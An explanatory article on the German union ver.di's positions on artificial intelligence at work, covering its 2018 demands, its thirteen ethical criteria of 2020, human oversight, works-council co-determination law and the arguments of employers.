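# The German services union ver.di on artificial intelligence at work

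## What is ver.di, and how did it come to have a position on AI?

ver.di, short for *Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft* (United Services Union), is the German trade union for service workers. It organises people in banks, insurance companies, call centres, public offices, hospitals, shops and the media. Since November 2018 it has published positions on artificial intelligence at work, covering what AI should be for, which standards a system should meet and how much say employees should have over it.

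Five unions merged to form ver.di in Berlin on 19 March 2001. They had organised, respectively, public services and transport; the post; commerce and finance; the media; and salaried staff across all industries. Ver.di has about 1.9 million members, down from about 2.04 million in 2015, though the Berlin newspaper taz reported rising numbers at the time of the union's 2023 congress. It is Germany's second largest union, after the metalworkers' union IG Metall, which had 2,015,495 members at the end of 2025, according to its *Hintergrundinformationen zur Jahrespressekonferenz 2026* (2026).

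Both unions belong to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), an umbrella body of eight unions. DGB policy does not bind its members, so ver.di writes its own positions on AI. It also lobbies alongside the DGB on matters such as the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for providers and users of AI according to risk.

Frank Werneke has chaired ver.di since September 2019. He was the only candidate, according to Arbeiter:innenmacht's *Bundeskongress ver.di* (2019), a critical far-left report on that year's congress. He had run the union's media division for years and then managed finances and membership on the federal executive. He now speaks regularly about AI. In early November 2026 he called for clear rules and, according to Marks's *KI verändert die Arbeitswelt rasant* (2026), backed European cloud services.

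How much the union's members work with AI varies widely. In the DGB's 2022 survey of job quality, 21% of the service employees surveyed worked with AI. The share was 41% in information and communication and 37% in finance and insurance. These figures are from *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* (Müller, 2023), a set of slides by the head of ver.di's department for Innovation and Good Work.

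### Good work, and who negotiates it

ver.di judges AI by a standard that it also applies to pay, hours and staffing, "good work" (*Gute Arbeit*). In ver.di's *Zentrale Anforderungen an die demokratischen Parteien zur Bundestagswahl 2025*, a list of election demands that Werneke signed in December 2024, good work means collectively agreed pay, social security, healthy conditions, and room for employees to decide for themselves and have a say. The idea is older than the union's interest in AI. It is already a guiding idea in the declaration of principles of March 2010, which LabourNet (2023), a left-wing labour news site, includes in a collection of ver.di documents.

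Wille (2022) applied the standard to digital work in *Gute digitale Arbeit*, a talk from the same ver.di department. Wille asked what happens to jobs, how people acquire the skills they need, and whether they can live decently and securely from the work. Wille also asked how employees take part in designing healthy work, and who holds the data and for what purpose.

Much of the answer depends on councils that are legally separate from the union. Employees in a German private firm can elect a works council (*Betriebsrat*), and those in a public office can elect a staff council (*Personalrat*). These councils represent everyone in the workplace, union member or not, and cannot call a strike. The employer only has to inform the council about some subjects but has to consult it about others. The strongest right is co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*). In a private firm, this means the employer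 needs the works council's consent on certain matters listed in law, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree.

A works agreement is a binding contract between a works council and an employer; the public-sector form is called a service agreement. A collective agreement is a contract between the union itself and an employer or employers' association. Collective agreements normally set pay and working hours, and the law largely prevents works agreements from covering subjects that collective agreements usually settle.

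Müller describes two bots that the insurance group Ergo uses in its long-term care insurance business. One of them reads medical assessments and passes what it does not resolve to staff. ver.di concluded a collective agreement with Ergo on a "social framework" for such changes, and the works council negotiated its own agreement on the procedure for AI.

Collective agreements that deal directly with AI came late. In February 2025, ver.di and the actors' union BFFS announced one for film and television production, with rules on consent and pay when producers use digital replicas of actors. The two unions thought it was probably the first in Germany, according to their press release in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the slides of a conference by Berlin's central staff council (HPR).

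### How the union adopts a position

ver.di's highest body is the federal congress, which meets every four years. In 2019, about 1,000 delegates spent seven days setting the union's direction until 2023 and electing the chair, the federal executive and the union council (*Gewerkschaftsrat*). Delegates vote on each member of the executive separately. At the 2015 congress, Lothar Schröder, whose division covered telecommunications and IT, won 767 of 836 valid votes (Fraktion DIE LINKE, *Kurzbericht ver.di BuKo 2015*, 2015). He later sat as an expert on the German parliament's commission of inquiry into AI.

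Policy proposals go to the congress as motions, which delegates can amend. In 2019 the first real dispute was over the lead motion on good work and good services, which LabourNet (2019) considered fairly harmless. One amendment would have added a demand for a 30-hour week. Another asked for a broad debate within ver.di about a 30-hour week without loss of pay and with extra staff to cover the lost hours.

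Between congresses, the union council can take positions, as it did on the war in Ukraine in March 2022, and the executive runs the union. The department for Innovation and Good Work at the Berlin headquarters does the detailed work on AI. Müller leads it, and Karl-Heinz Brandl led it before her. The department publishes surveys, organises online events for council members and brings ver.di's divisions together in a working group on digital work. That group held workshops from 2017 to 2020, and in June 2021 ver.di published its recommendations for agreements on digitalisation and AI.

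These documents differ considerably in force. A congress resolution binds ver.di's own officers and bodies, but not employers. Position papers and recommendations carry less weight even inside the union and serve mostly as a source of arguments and draft wording. The union's demands bind an employer only through legislation or a collective, works or service agreement. The city of Stuttgart's staff council, for instance, has a service agreement on digitalisation and AI, which the DGB's regional branch presents as an example in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Arbeitswelt*.

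Collective agreements also need the members' approval. In the public-sector pay round of early 2026, negotiators reached a settlement on 14 February, and the union's bargaining commission recommended it by a large majority. Members then had until 9 March to vote online, and the commission was due to meet again on 12 March (ver.di, 2026). Müller's slides present the first AI paper as ver.di's "first positions" and list no vote on it by members or by a named body.

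### The road to the first AI paper

ver.di had been writing about digital technology for ten years by then. In 2008 it backed the Berlin Manifesto, ten demands about public services in the information society, among them open access, data protection, stronger co-determination and no privatisation of public goods online. An update was under way in September 2018, when Annette Mühlberg, who led the union's project group on digitalisation, presented its themes to a data protection conference in Kiel.

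Mühlberg (2018) argued in *Gemeinwohl, Demokratie und Gute Arbeit in der digitalen Gesellschaft* that employers such as call centres must not measure their employees' emotions and use AI to assign work on that basis. This was a practical concern for ver.di, which had members in call centres. Brandl, in *Digitale Arbeitswelten*, had already drawn attention to a May 2015 newspaper report about software, on sale to companies, that built a personality profile from a few minutes of recorded speech. According to the newspaper, the software found about 90% of what psychologists find in days of testing. This is weak evidence that the software worked, but an employer who believed the claim might still have rejected someone because of their profile.

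Mühlberg also argued that co-determination over software requires that somebody can explain the software, a point that recurs in the union's later work. If a works council cannot find out how a program distributes tasks, it has nothing definite to agree to or refuse. Mühlberg therefore wanted no "black box" in systems that organise work. People had to be able to understand how the software functions and what it might lead to, and then to change it. The slides give New York's algorithmic impact assessment for public agencies as an example.

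ver.di's first paper devoted to AI followed in November 2018. The federal government adopted its own AI strategy in the same month, with the main emphasis, as the DGB saw it, on promoting "AI Made in Germany". The union revised its paper in May 2019, the month of its AI congress *Wer steuert wen?* (Who steers whom?). The programme, published by Wissenschaftsjahr, the research ministry's science-year campaign, included labour minister Hubertus Heil, Werneke (then deputy chair) and a workshop on what algorithms mean for co-determination.

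### For what purpose, what and how should algorithms learn?

That question is the paper's title, and the paper puts purpose first. In Müller's summary, ver.di wants a vision of society, developed through public dialogue, to guide the use of AI in Germany, and it wants democratic procedures and public debate to shape how AI develops. It also wants ethical rules and criteria for good work to be conditions of AI's use. Some uses should be off limits, and the paper's example of such a "red line" is a ban on autonomous weapons.

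This is the most ambitious part of the paper and also the vaguest. The summary includes no procedure for the public to agree on a vision, and no indication of what should happen when a company's purpose conflicts with it. The question is sensible enough. The health insurer AOK Nordost introduced a virtual care adviser called EVA in 2020 and later switched it off. Its spokeswoman told ver.di's magazine that this was because hardly anybody used it.

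The demands on individual systems are more workable, and several borrow from data protection law. Suppose an insurer wants software that sorts incoming claims.

- It would first have to define a responsible body, so that employees and customers know who answers for the system.
- Purpose limits would tie the software to sorting claims. The insurer could not later use the same records to rank its clerks by speed.
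- An impact assessment on the model of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, would set out the likely harm to people and the safeguards against it. Under the GDPR, organisations must do this before they begin high-risk processing of personal data.
- Thorough testing would show how the software performs on real claims, and fixed mechanisms for intervention would let people step in when it goes wrong.
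- Product liability would give those who suffer damage from a defective system a claim against its manufacturer.

ver.di also wanted a duty to label chatbots and artificial voice agents, so that callers know they are dealing with a machine, and more public research on AI safety, on work and on the consequences of technology. The remaining demands, on shorter working time, training, social insurance, workplace risk assessments and early participation by councils ("good work by design"), concern jobs and workers' rights more than the systems themselves.

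The paper addresses several parties. A works council can negotiate about testing or purpose limits in its own firm, but product liability and autonomous weapons are matters for legislators and governments. The paper is therefore more of a political programme than a template for agreements, which probably explains why ver.di went on to write ethical guidelines in 2020 that developers, buyers and councils can use as a checklist.

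Some of what ver.di asked for in 2018 has since become European law. According to the overview in HPR's slides, the EU AI Act imposes transparency duties for chatbots, bans social scoring, and classes systems for managing employees as high-risk. The regulation does not cover military AI. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to ver.di, since others were pushing in a similar direction. In October 2019, for example, the federal government's Data Ethics Commission proposed a graded model for assessing algorithmic systems, as the DGB noted.

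ver.di still stands by the paper. Müller showed the same list of demands at the Berlin staff council conference in June 2026, after generative AI had spread through offices. A survey of April 2024 that she cited had found at least one AI application in regular use at 51% of larger service companies in sectors inclined towards AI, or 67% with pilot projects. The organisers had put Müller down as the "contra" speaker in a debate on whether AI is a curse or a blessing, which did not quite fit: one of the slides recommends introducing AI well over having to switch it off again.

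### What the congresses decided

Delegates at ver.di's sixth federal congress, held in Berlin from 17 to 22 September 2023, later backed the red line on autonomous weapons. They adopted resolution E 084, "Perspectives for peace, security and disarmament in a world in upheaval", which LabourNet's *ver.di-Dokumente zu Krieg, Frieden, (Ab-) Rüstung* (2023) lists. In the passage on AI, which ver.di's *Thesenpapier Militarisierung der Forschung* reproduces, the delegates reject the development of autonomous weapons and their use by the German armed forces, and call on the federal government to work for a worldwide ban. They also oppose any pressure on public universities and research institutes, for example through chronic underfunding, to do research for new weapons.

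The congress record is thinner on AI and digitalisation at work. No text of a resolution on the subject from 2019 or 2023 was available, so it is unclear what the delegates demanded or whether the later congress added anything. The union's position on workplace AI is easier to follow in statements from its other levels. In *Stellungnahme 18/1177*, ver.di's North Rhine-Westphalia branch told the state parliament in January 2024 that good work and legal certainty for employees must be part of the planning from the start. The election demands that Werneke signed in December 2024 included more co-determination for works and staff councils over the use of AI.

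## What do ver.di's ethical guidelines ask of an AI system?

ver.di's ethical guidelines of 2020 consist of thirteen criteria for people who plan, develop or buy AI systems. Müller describes them as orientation, a checklist and practical help, and as a step towards a catalogue of requirements against which a buyer can check a product. ver.di also wanted to bring a union view into discussions about standards with bodies such as the German Informatics Society.

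A checklist helps most before the employer signs a contract, because an employer who has already bought a system can adjust its settings and train staff but can rarely change what the developer built it to optimise. This is the reasoning behind "good work by design", which the DGB proposed in January 2019 and worked out in more detail in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für Gute Arbeit* (2020). Under this approach, employees and their representatives take part from the moment the firm defines the AI's purpose. If the firm buys a system from outside, they help write the requirements.

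Participation should continue after the launch, because a learning system can change in use. Müller cites a white paper from acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, which suggests an AI council with equal numbers from both sides, or "living agreements" that the parties revise regularly.

A research project called humAIn work.lab tried a version of this between September 2020 and August 2023. Customer service employees and IT development departments worked out together what had to improve in the employees' AI tools. They discussed training, strain and how well the software had to perform. IBM and a Deutsche Telekom service company took part. ver.di and the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) were both partners for spreading the results, so they probably don't disagree much about early participation itself.

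### Purpose and society

Müller's slides list the thirteen criteria by heading. The DGB's paper contains questions for companies on many of the same topics, and these questions help show what the headings can mean in practice. Suppose a call centre wants to buy software that routes calls and suggests answers to its agents.

The first criterion is usefulness, which in the German heading also includes giving meaning. The call centre would have to say what problem the software solves, and for whom. The DGB asks whether a firm has documented its goals in a form that people can understand and check, and whether it can foresee conflicts between those goals. In the call centre, shortening calls could conflict with satisfying callers.

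Accessibility means that everyone can use the system, including a blind agent or a caller with a speech impairment. Non-discrimination shares a heading with inclusion and gender justice. Here the buyer would want to know whether the speech recognition works as well with a strong accent as with standard German. Sustainability is harder to check before buying, because only the vendor or its cloud provider has the energy figures the call centre would need.

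For non-discrimination, there is at least a procedure to copy. KIDD, a project funded by the labour ministry, brings together up to 15 people with different perspectives, in consultation with the employees' representatives, and turns their concerns into requirements for the IT department. According to Müller's slides, such a panel identifies about 80% of an AI system's problems. This figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many problems a system has in total.

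The criteria can also conflict. Checking whether software treats disabled employees worse requires knowing which employees are disabled, and personality rights protect that kind of data.

### The job

Four criteria concern the people who work with the system. One covers job security and training opportunities. In the call centre, this means asking which posts the software affects and whether the agents get time to learn it. The DGB specifies additional time, because agents would otherwise have to learn between calls.

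Room to act and decide depends on whether an agent may depart from the suggested answer and on what happens afterwards. An agent who is allowed to depart from it still has no real choice if the software records every departure and a supervisor counts each one as an error.

This criterion overlaps with health. VBG (2026), a statutory accident insurer, reviewed research on AI and strain at work up to spring 2026. It lists unrealistic expectations, a lack of change management, and algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or assesses work, among the critical factors. The introduction to *3 Questions for Nadine Müller*, an interview on the German AI expert platform Plattform Lernende Systeme, mentions relief for employees, but also feeling controlled from outside, overload and fear of losing one's job. A risk assessment therefore has to cover how the agents' work changes, as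 well as screens and chairs.

In German law, personality rights protect a person's dignity, privacy and control over their own data. The call centre would have to settle who may listen to recordings, how long to keep them and whether it may use them to predict an agent's performance. The DGB wants agreements to prohibit employers from taking action under employment law, such as issuing a warning or dismissal, based on the analysis of employee data. It has little trust in individual consent. German courts set strict requirements for consent in employment, where the employee depends on the employer asking for it.

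A vendor cannot promise any of these four things on its own, so anyone using this part of the guidelines as a checklist for buying software needs answers from the employer. Müller says the consequences depend on how a firm designs the whole arrangement of technology, work organisation, performance targets and training, not on "the" AI. The same routing software could relieve the agents in one call centre and wear them out in another.

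### The system

The other five criteria are more technical. Safety and robustness mean that the software keeps working acceptably when the phone line is poor or a caller asks something unexpected. The same heading covers the labelling of AI, which ver.di had already demanded for chatbots in 2018. Controllability means that people can direct, correct and stop the system. Explainability concerns the reasons for a result, such as why a call went to a particular agent. Transparency is broader and includes the system's purpose, its data and how the firm uses it.

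The last heading combines data quality with responsibility and liability. If a vendor trained its software on outdated policy terms and an agent reads a wrong answer to a customer, the vendor, the employer and the agent may each blame somebody else. The contract has to settle who is responsible for the data before that happens.

*People Analytics muss den Menschen zugutekommen*, a study from the DGB's research foundation, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, compares twenty sets of AI guidelines and sorts their recommendations by procedural and substantive values. Of the values on ver.di's list, explainability and transparency are procedural. They let a works council discover that a system discriminates or harms health, but a fully explained system can still do both.

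### What must be disclosed, and to whom

The DGB wants vendors to supply an information leaflet, which it compares to the one in a packet of medicine. The leaflet would cover data quality and security, freedom from discrimination, usability and the factors that influence a result. It would also explain the decision criteria in ordinary language and describe how a user can check, trace and correct the system's decisions. The DGB also wants a certification procedure for vendors.

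A leaflet of this kind is for the employer and the council, who have to decide whether and how to use the product. Employees need to know what data the firm processes about them, for what purpose, who sees it and when the firm deletes it. Customers need to know that a machine is answering and how to get a wrong decision corrected.

The DGB points out that with platform-based products, only the vendor can access the parameters that steer an assistance system. It therefore wants disclosure of who sets them, and co-determination on the matter. An employer who rents such software may be unable to answer the council's questions even if it wants to.

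AI systems have also become harder to explain since 2020. A program that ranks claims by six factors can come with a list of those factors and their weights. A large language model that drafts a reply has no comparable list, and any explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced the text. A buyer of such a system can still demand error rates, test results on the buyer's own cases and a record of changes between versions. These would meet much of the transparency criterion, though they would not explain any single answer.

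### Who must be able to step in, and at what point

Several of the thirteen criteria concern human oversight, mainly controllability, explainability and room to decide. In its paper, the DGB gives priority to human decision-making authority and oversight in the design and use of self-learning algorithms.

In the call centre, management and the works council would classify the uses by risk before the launch and could exclude some altogether, such as scoring agents by their tone of voice. During a call, the agent could ignore the system's suggestions. Afterwards, a supervisor or specialist could trace a wrong result and reverse it. Somebody would also need the authority to switch the whole system off. The DGB wants firms to define employees' discretion and responsibilities according to how far the software makes decisions or only supports them. It also raises the idea of a complaints office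 for AI.

In November 2026 Werneke put the demand more sharply, calling for rules under which a human always takes the essential decisions, for instance in personnel matters, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Verdi-Chef will eigene europäische KI-Entwicklung*. The word "essential" is hard to apply. Hiring and dismissal clearly count, but a shift plan, which software routinely draws up, may matter more to a single parent than a small bonus.

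European law already contains two rules on the subject. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This protects job applicants as well as insurance customers. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. The person must still have safeguards, which in the case of contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the decision.

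Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

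Werneke asks for more than either rule requires. The GDPR permits fully automated decisions in the excepted cases, and Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that a person make each decision. The details of the AI Act's requirements also depend on technical standards, and Müller warned in 2023 that unions have hardly any influence on how these are developed.

### When the human only approves

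A firm can easily satisfy a rule that a human must decide without serving the rule's purpose. If software proposes decisions and a clerk clicks "approve" two hundred times a day, the firm can still say that people made them all. Müller's slides include a useful distinction from the Data Ethics Commission between algorithm-based, algorithm-driven and algorithm-determined decisions.

When a firm recruits with AI, the decision is algorithm-based if the recruiter reads all the applications and treats the software's score as one piece of information. If the software shows only the ten applicants it ranks highest, the recruiter still chooses, but only from those ten, and the decision is algorithm-driven. If the software sends out the rejections itself, the decision is algorithm-determined. Taken literally, Werneke's demand excludes only automatic rejection, though applicants might see little difference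 between that and being left off the list of ten.

Public offices have the same problem. According to HPR's slides from the Berlin staff council conference of June 2026, the consultant Ralph Naumann proposed that AI should check applications and draft official notices, while a human keeps the final reasoning and decision. His slides also describe administrations that lose experienced staff while the tasks remain and expectations rise. A new employee with a heavy workload is poorly placed to contradict a well-written draft.

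EU law has begun to address automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 of the AI Act expressly mentions it. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on the credit agency SCHUFA, whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank draws strongly on it, so the rule may apply even when someone at the bank signs off on the decision.

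The objection is a good one against a requirement for human approval alone. It is weaker against ver.di's criteria taken together, because a clerk who has an explanation, the original documents and room to disagree can do more than approve. The clerk also needs time, which none of the thirteen headings mentions. A firm could check whether its oversight works by counting how often staff reject a proposal. A low number could mean that the software is good or that the staff are inattentive, and the firm could tell which by mixing in a few proposals it knows are wrong.

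### Ergo's care insurance

The insurer Ergo's two long-term care insurance bots, mentioned earlier, are a useful test because ver.di itself presents the case. Müller summarises the account from a report by the union's education policy section. One bot reads medical assessments and leaves unresolved cases to staff. It had to learn which passages belong in letters to customers and which findings trigger payments for past periods.

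Nicole Schmieden, an insurance clerk there, says it already reads the data very well. She finds that it takes work off her and makes the rest more interesting. Her department had not shrunk, and management had said it would cut no jobs.

This is reasonable evidence on usefulness and, up to that point, on job security. The evidence on health and room to decide is encouraging but thin, because it is one employee's view in a report by the union that negotiated the agreement. Staff are presumably left with the awkward cases, and a day of nothing else may be more interesting but also more tiring.

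The account leaves the most questions open about oversight. Passing unresolved cases to a clerk protects against the errors that the software notices. If the software misreads an assessment and treats the case as settled, the letter goes out without a clerk seeing it. Judging controllability would require knowing whether Ergo checks a sample of the settled cases, how many errors it finds and how a customer can object. German data protection law allows insurers to automate decisions that grant what the customer asked for, but a refusal generally needs more safeguards. It is unclear from the account whether Ergo's software treats the two differently. The account also does not cover explainability, discrimination, accessibility, sustainability, data quality or liability.

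It is uncertain how far the bot was AI, since Müller's slides date its use to April 2014 but list a first AI application, for checking invoices, under 2019. The 2019 application selects cases of daily sickness benefit for further examination. It seems the more sensitive of the two, because customers it selects must undergo a check that others avoid.

### The ten theses of November 2026

About a week after Werneke's interview, ver.di published a joint position paper with Fraunhofer IAO, an institute for applied research on work and organisation. *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) announces ten guiding theses on designing work to combine technological possibilities and potential for innovation with employees' interests. Its subtitle translates as "involve employees, strengthen innovation".

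The joint paper keeps good work and participation from the 2020 guidelines but gives innovation new prominence. Müller gave the purpose of the guidelines as good work, the common good and good services, whereas the joint paper starts from the question of how companies can use AI's potential while securing good working conditions. An employer might ask that question, which is perhaps the point of writing with an institute that works for companies.

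The announcement describes the paper's aim but does not go through its theses, so it is no evidence that ver.di has dropped requirements such as liability or explainability. Werneke had insisted on human decisions only days earlier, so a general softening of the union's position is unlikely.

### Guidelines that bind nobody

An employer can ignore the thirteen criteria without breaking any rule. In March 2020 the union confederation DGB made a similar complaint about the ethical approach of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finding it so general that it neglected legal, economic and cultural conditions. The DGB saw a broad political consensus on AI in the abstract but no concrete proposals for rules at work.

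ver.di's answer lies in the use it intends for the list. A company or public office that is buying a system can turn a criterion into a contract term. "Robustness" then becomes a maximum error rate on the buyer's own cases, and "explainability" a duty to document the factors behind each result. Once the vendor has signed, the term is enforceable, although the guideline never was.

This works if the buyer wants it to. The DGB was more cautious about its own questions, which it described as orientation for negotiations in the firm rather than a checklist. The difference matters where management has little interest in the criteria, because management can complete a checklist quickly and alone, while a negotiation requires a second party with the right to say no.

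## What say does ver.di want workers to have?

A German works council can already refuse its consent to some AI systems, mainly those that can monitor employees, but ver.di considers this right too narrow. The union wants councils to share in decisions about a system from the first plan until the employer replaces it or switches it off.

### What a works council can demand today

The rights come from the Works Constitution Act, the law on works councils in private firms. Under section 80, a council is responsible for checking that the employer complies with laws, collective agreements and works agreements. It can also propose measures, though the employer does not have to accept them. Under section 90, an employer that plans to introduce AI must inform the council in good time and discuss the consequences with it early enough for its suggestions to affect the plan, but the employer then decides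 alone.

Section 87 is stronger because it requires the council's consent. It covers rules on conduct in the workplace (number 1), technology that monitors behaviour or performance (number 6) and health protection (number 7). Number 6 is the most useful for AI. The Federal Labour Court has long applied it to any technology capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. Most office software records who did what and when, so number 6 usually covers it. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

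Section 95 covers guidelines on how an employer selects people for hiring, transfer or dismissal. The employer needs the works council's consent for these guidelines, and in firms with more than 500 employees the council can insist on having them.

An employer can easily overlook one of these rights. The law firm Covington lists them in a table in its guide, *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), and advises companies to check early whether they need to involve the council. Public offices have their own laws. For federal offices, Müller's slides in HPR list eleven provisions that matter for AI, including co-determination over monitoring technology.

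### What the 2021 Act added

The Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021 put AI into the Works Constitution Act for the first time. Section 90 now mentions AI, and section 95 also applies when an AI system draws up the selection guidelines. The most practical change was to section 80, where the law now treats an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess an AI system, so the council no longer has to prove the need. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the cost.

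Germany's federal government also argued in its bill that works councils had too little power to agree specific training measures with employers (Bundesregierung, 2021). The Act therefore lets either side call in the conciliation board over training, but the board can only mediate, and the employer can still refuse.

ver.di found this disappointing. According to Müller, the union had asked for easier access to experts back in the labour ministry's "Work 4.0" debate about digital work, and the ministry had considered the idea. The Act then eased access for AI alone. A council that faces complicated scheduling software without AI must still argue that it needs help, and the two sides may first have to argue about whether the software counts as AI.

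The union's larger complaint is that the Act did not clarify what a council can do about AI. For example, an expert may warn the council that a new system will leave employees with only the most difficult calls. If the council has no right to co-determine how the employer divides up the work, it can only pass the warning on to management, which may ignore it.

### The Hamburg ChatGPT decision

A case in Hamburg shows how an employer can introduce AI without needing the works council's consent. A global manufacturer of medical technology allowed its employees to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on the intranet. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the works council applied for a temporary injunction against using the tools and publishing the guidelines.

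The Hamburg labour court rejected the application on 16 January 2024. It found no right of co-determination under numbers 1, 6 or 7 of section 87, according to LexBlog. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that employees used the tools voluntarily and only through a browser, so the court saw no risk of surveillance. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses the condition that the employer had not provided any AI infrastructure of its own. The council would have a much better case if employees used company accounts, whose records an employer may be able to read.

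The Hamburg court was ruling on an urgent application at first instance, and its decision does not bind other courts. The situation is common, though. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees by the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Among those who had increased their use of AI over the previous five years, only 48.6% said their employer had officially introduced the most important application. Some of the others presumably use private accounts, as in Hamburg. Their work may change considerably before the employer introduces anything that requires consent.

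### A right over the whole process

ver.di's answer is a binding "procedural" right of co-determination. Today's strongest rights attach to particular subjects, above all monitoring. A procedural right would make the steps themselves a matter for joint decision: who takes part, what the employer must disclose and test, and when the two sides look at the system again. Müller wants it to cover the entire process, including the connections between systems.

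The DGB's more detailed version would let works councils start negotiations on AI themselves and enforce a framework agreement on the procedure. These rights would also apply when a third party runs the system for the employer.

| Stage | Works council's rights today | Under the DGB's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The employer informs and consults the council, then decides alone. | Both sides agree on the procedure before the employer buys the software. |
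| Assessment | The employer assesses data protection and health risks where the law requires it. | A compulsory assessment also covers jobs, roles, training and responsibility. |
| Launch | The council must consent on monitoring, conduct and health. | The council also has a say over how work, workplaces and staffing plans change. |
| Operation | The employer needs new consent if an update affects one of those subjects. | The two sides evaluate the system in use and can change the rules. |
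| Deadlock | The conciliation board decides only where the law requires consent. | The board can also impose a procedure. |

The table combines two kinds of demand. A right over the procedure would let the council insist on a test or a review, but the insurer could still buy the software after completing every step. Co-determination over staffing plans would go much further, because German law mostly leaves such decisions to management. Müller asks for both, listing "further necessary" rights beside the procedural one. The procedural right seems easier to defend against the charge that councils want to run the company.

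ver.di's 2018 paper already made three demands that would support it: early participation, advice for councils and compulsory risk assessments. The DGB wants works and staff councils to have their own AI infrastructure as well as advice from outside experts. Since June 2022, ver.di has held online events on AI for council members about every two months.

ver.di wants risk assessments to be compulsory when AI is introduced. German occupational safety law already requires employers to assess the risks of work, including mental strain, and gives works councils a say in how they do it. An explicit duty for AI would still help, because it would fix when the employer has to act. Under the general rule, an employer can treat new software as a minor change and leave the old assessment in place.

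### How much influence employees report

The demand for stronger rights has support among the people who would use them, but the early evidence is thin. Müller presents ver.di's 2019 Innovation Barometer, which covered AI in the service sector, under headings that describe a wish for stronger co-determination rights and for more information and advice. The headings come without percentages or a sample size, so they show the direction of opinion but not its strength. Müller also cites a 2021 online survey by the research firm Input Consulting and concludes that co-determination urgently needs to be extended, but the survey was of works and staff council members, who have an interest in councils gaining more power.

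More than 13,000 people took part in ver.di's 2025 survey of the information and communications industry, which the DGB summarises. Only 5% said they had substantial influence on how their employer introduced AI. Nearly half, 48.6%, often or very often felt at the mercy of AI and digital technology, and 52.6% reported more monitoring. Dissatisfied employees may be more likely to answer a union survey, but that alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 5%.

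Written rules are also patchy. In a survey of about 10,000 employees by IGBCE, the union for mining, chemicals and energy, only a third said that their company had a works agreement on AI. Employees in IT and research heard about such agreements more often than those in production. The real share of companies with an agreement could be higher, since some employees may not know that theirs has one.

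### What agreements achieve without a new law

Employers and councils can reach agreements without waiting for parliament. ver.di recommends process agreements, which set out how a firm introduces, reviews and changes technology, so that it does not have to start again with each new tool. Its template, which Müller still showed in June 2026, has ten headings: definitions, aims, scope, principles, training, leadership, working time, health, job security, and a socially acceptable way out for employees who leave.

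Deutsche Telekom's AI manifesto of 2022 is the union's main example. According to Müller, it sets up a standard framework for all AI systems, under which critical ones are monitored especially closely. Besides the usual questions of IT co-determination, it covers whether a system is useful, controllable, robust and compatible with good work, so it overlaps considerably with ver.di's ethical guidelines. An expert group with equal numbers from management and the employees' side develops the risk model and tests it on real cases. The group recommends ways to limit the risks, but the company decides whether to follow them.

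IBM's German holding company has a works agreement on AI that applies across the companies in the group. The DGB counts IBM among its successful models, along with Telekom, Bosch, the city of Stuttgart and the Federal Employment Agency. The features it considers successful in such models are early discussion among everyone affected, a traffic-light system for risk, impact assessments and pilots in which employees give feedback. Unions can also win rules on AI in collective bargaining, as ver.di did for film and television in 2025.

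There is little evidence that these agreements improve work. Telekom and IBM both belong to the industry in which 5% of employees reported substantial influence. This figure does not prove that the agreements fail, because it covers many other companies and an employee may have little personal influence while the council has a lot. A fair test would compare workload, monitoring and the number of systems the employer changed or dropped in similar workplaces with and without an agreement.

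The DGB itself says that the models have had no wide effect, and that they work because the employers chose this path in their own interest. Firms that want to copy them have plenty of guidance. Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024), in *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, collect practical examples for councils. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes co-determination plans, checklists and a moderated dialogue in which the two sides settle what a system should do. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) offers councils and managers an annotated model agreement. More templates will probably not help much where management does not want an agreement or where there is no works council. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, considers standards beyond the single company indispensable in the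 medium term.

### The employers' case

Employers' main argument is that councils have enough rights already. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, told the Bundestag in 2023 that the existing rules on co-determination cover AI. They do cover many systems, because number 6 applies so widely. The argument is less convincing for a system that stores no personal data but changes what people do all day. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026) advises companies on when a works agreement on AI makes sense and what it should contain, so Bitkom does not oppose such agreements in principle.

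Cost and delay are the other objections. BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, criticised the 2021 bill on these grounds. It said that negotiating over technology takes immense effort and often produces only an agreement not to use any data on performance or behaviour. Free access to experts would add to the expense. BVAU suggested instead that the right to co-determination should lapse if an employer makes a binding declaration that it will not use the software for monitoring.

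Such a declaration would save time, but the council would lose its say over settings, access and deletion while the data continued to accumulate. BVAU identifies a real weakness, which is also the starting point for ver.di's complaint. Councils can refuse consent most easily on monitoring, so negotiations about AI tend to become negotiations about data, even when employees worry more about workload or skills.

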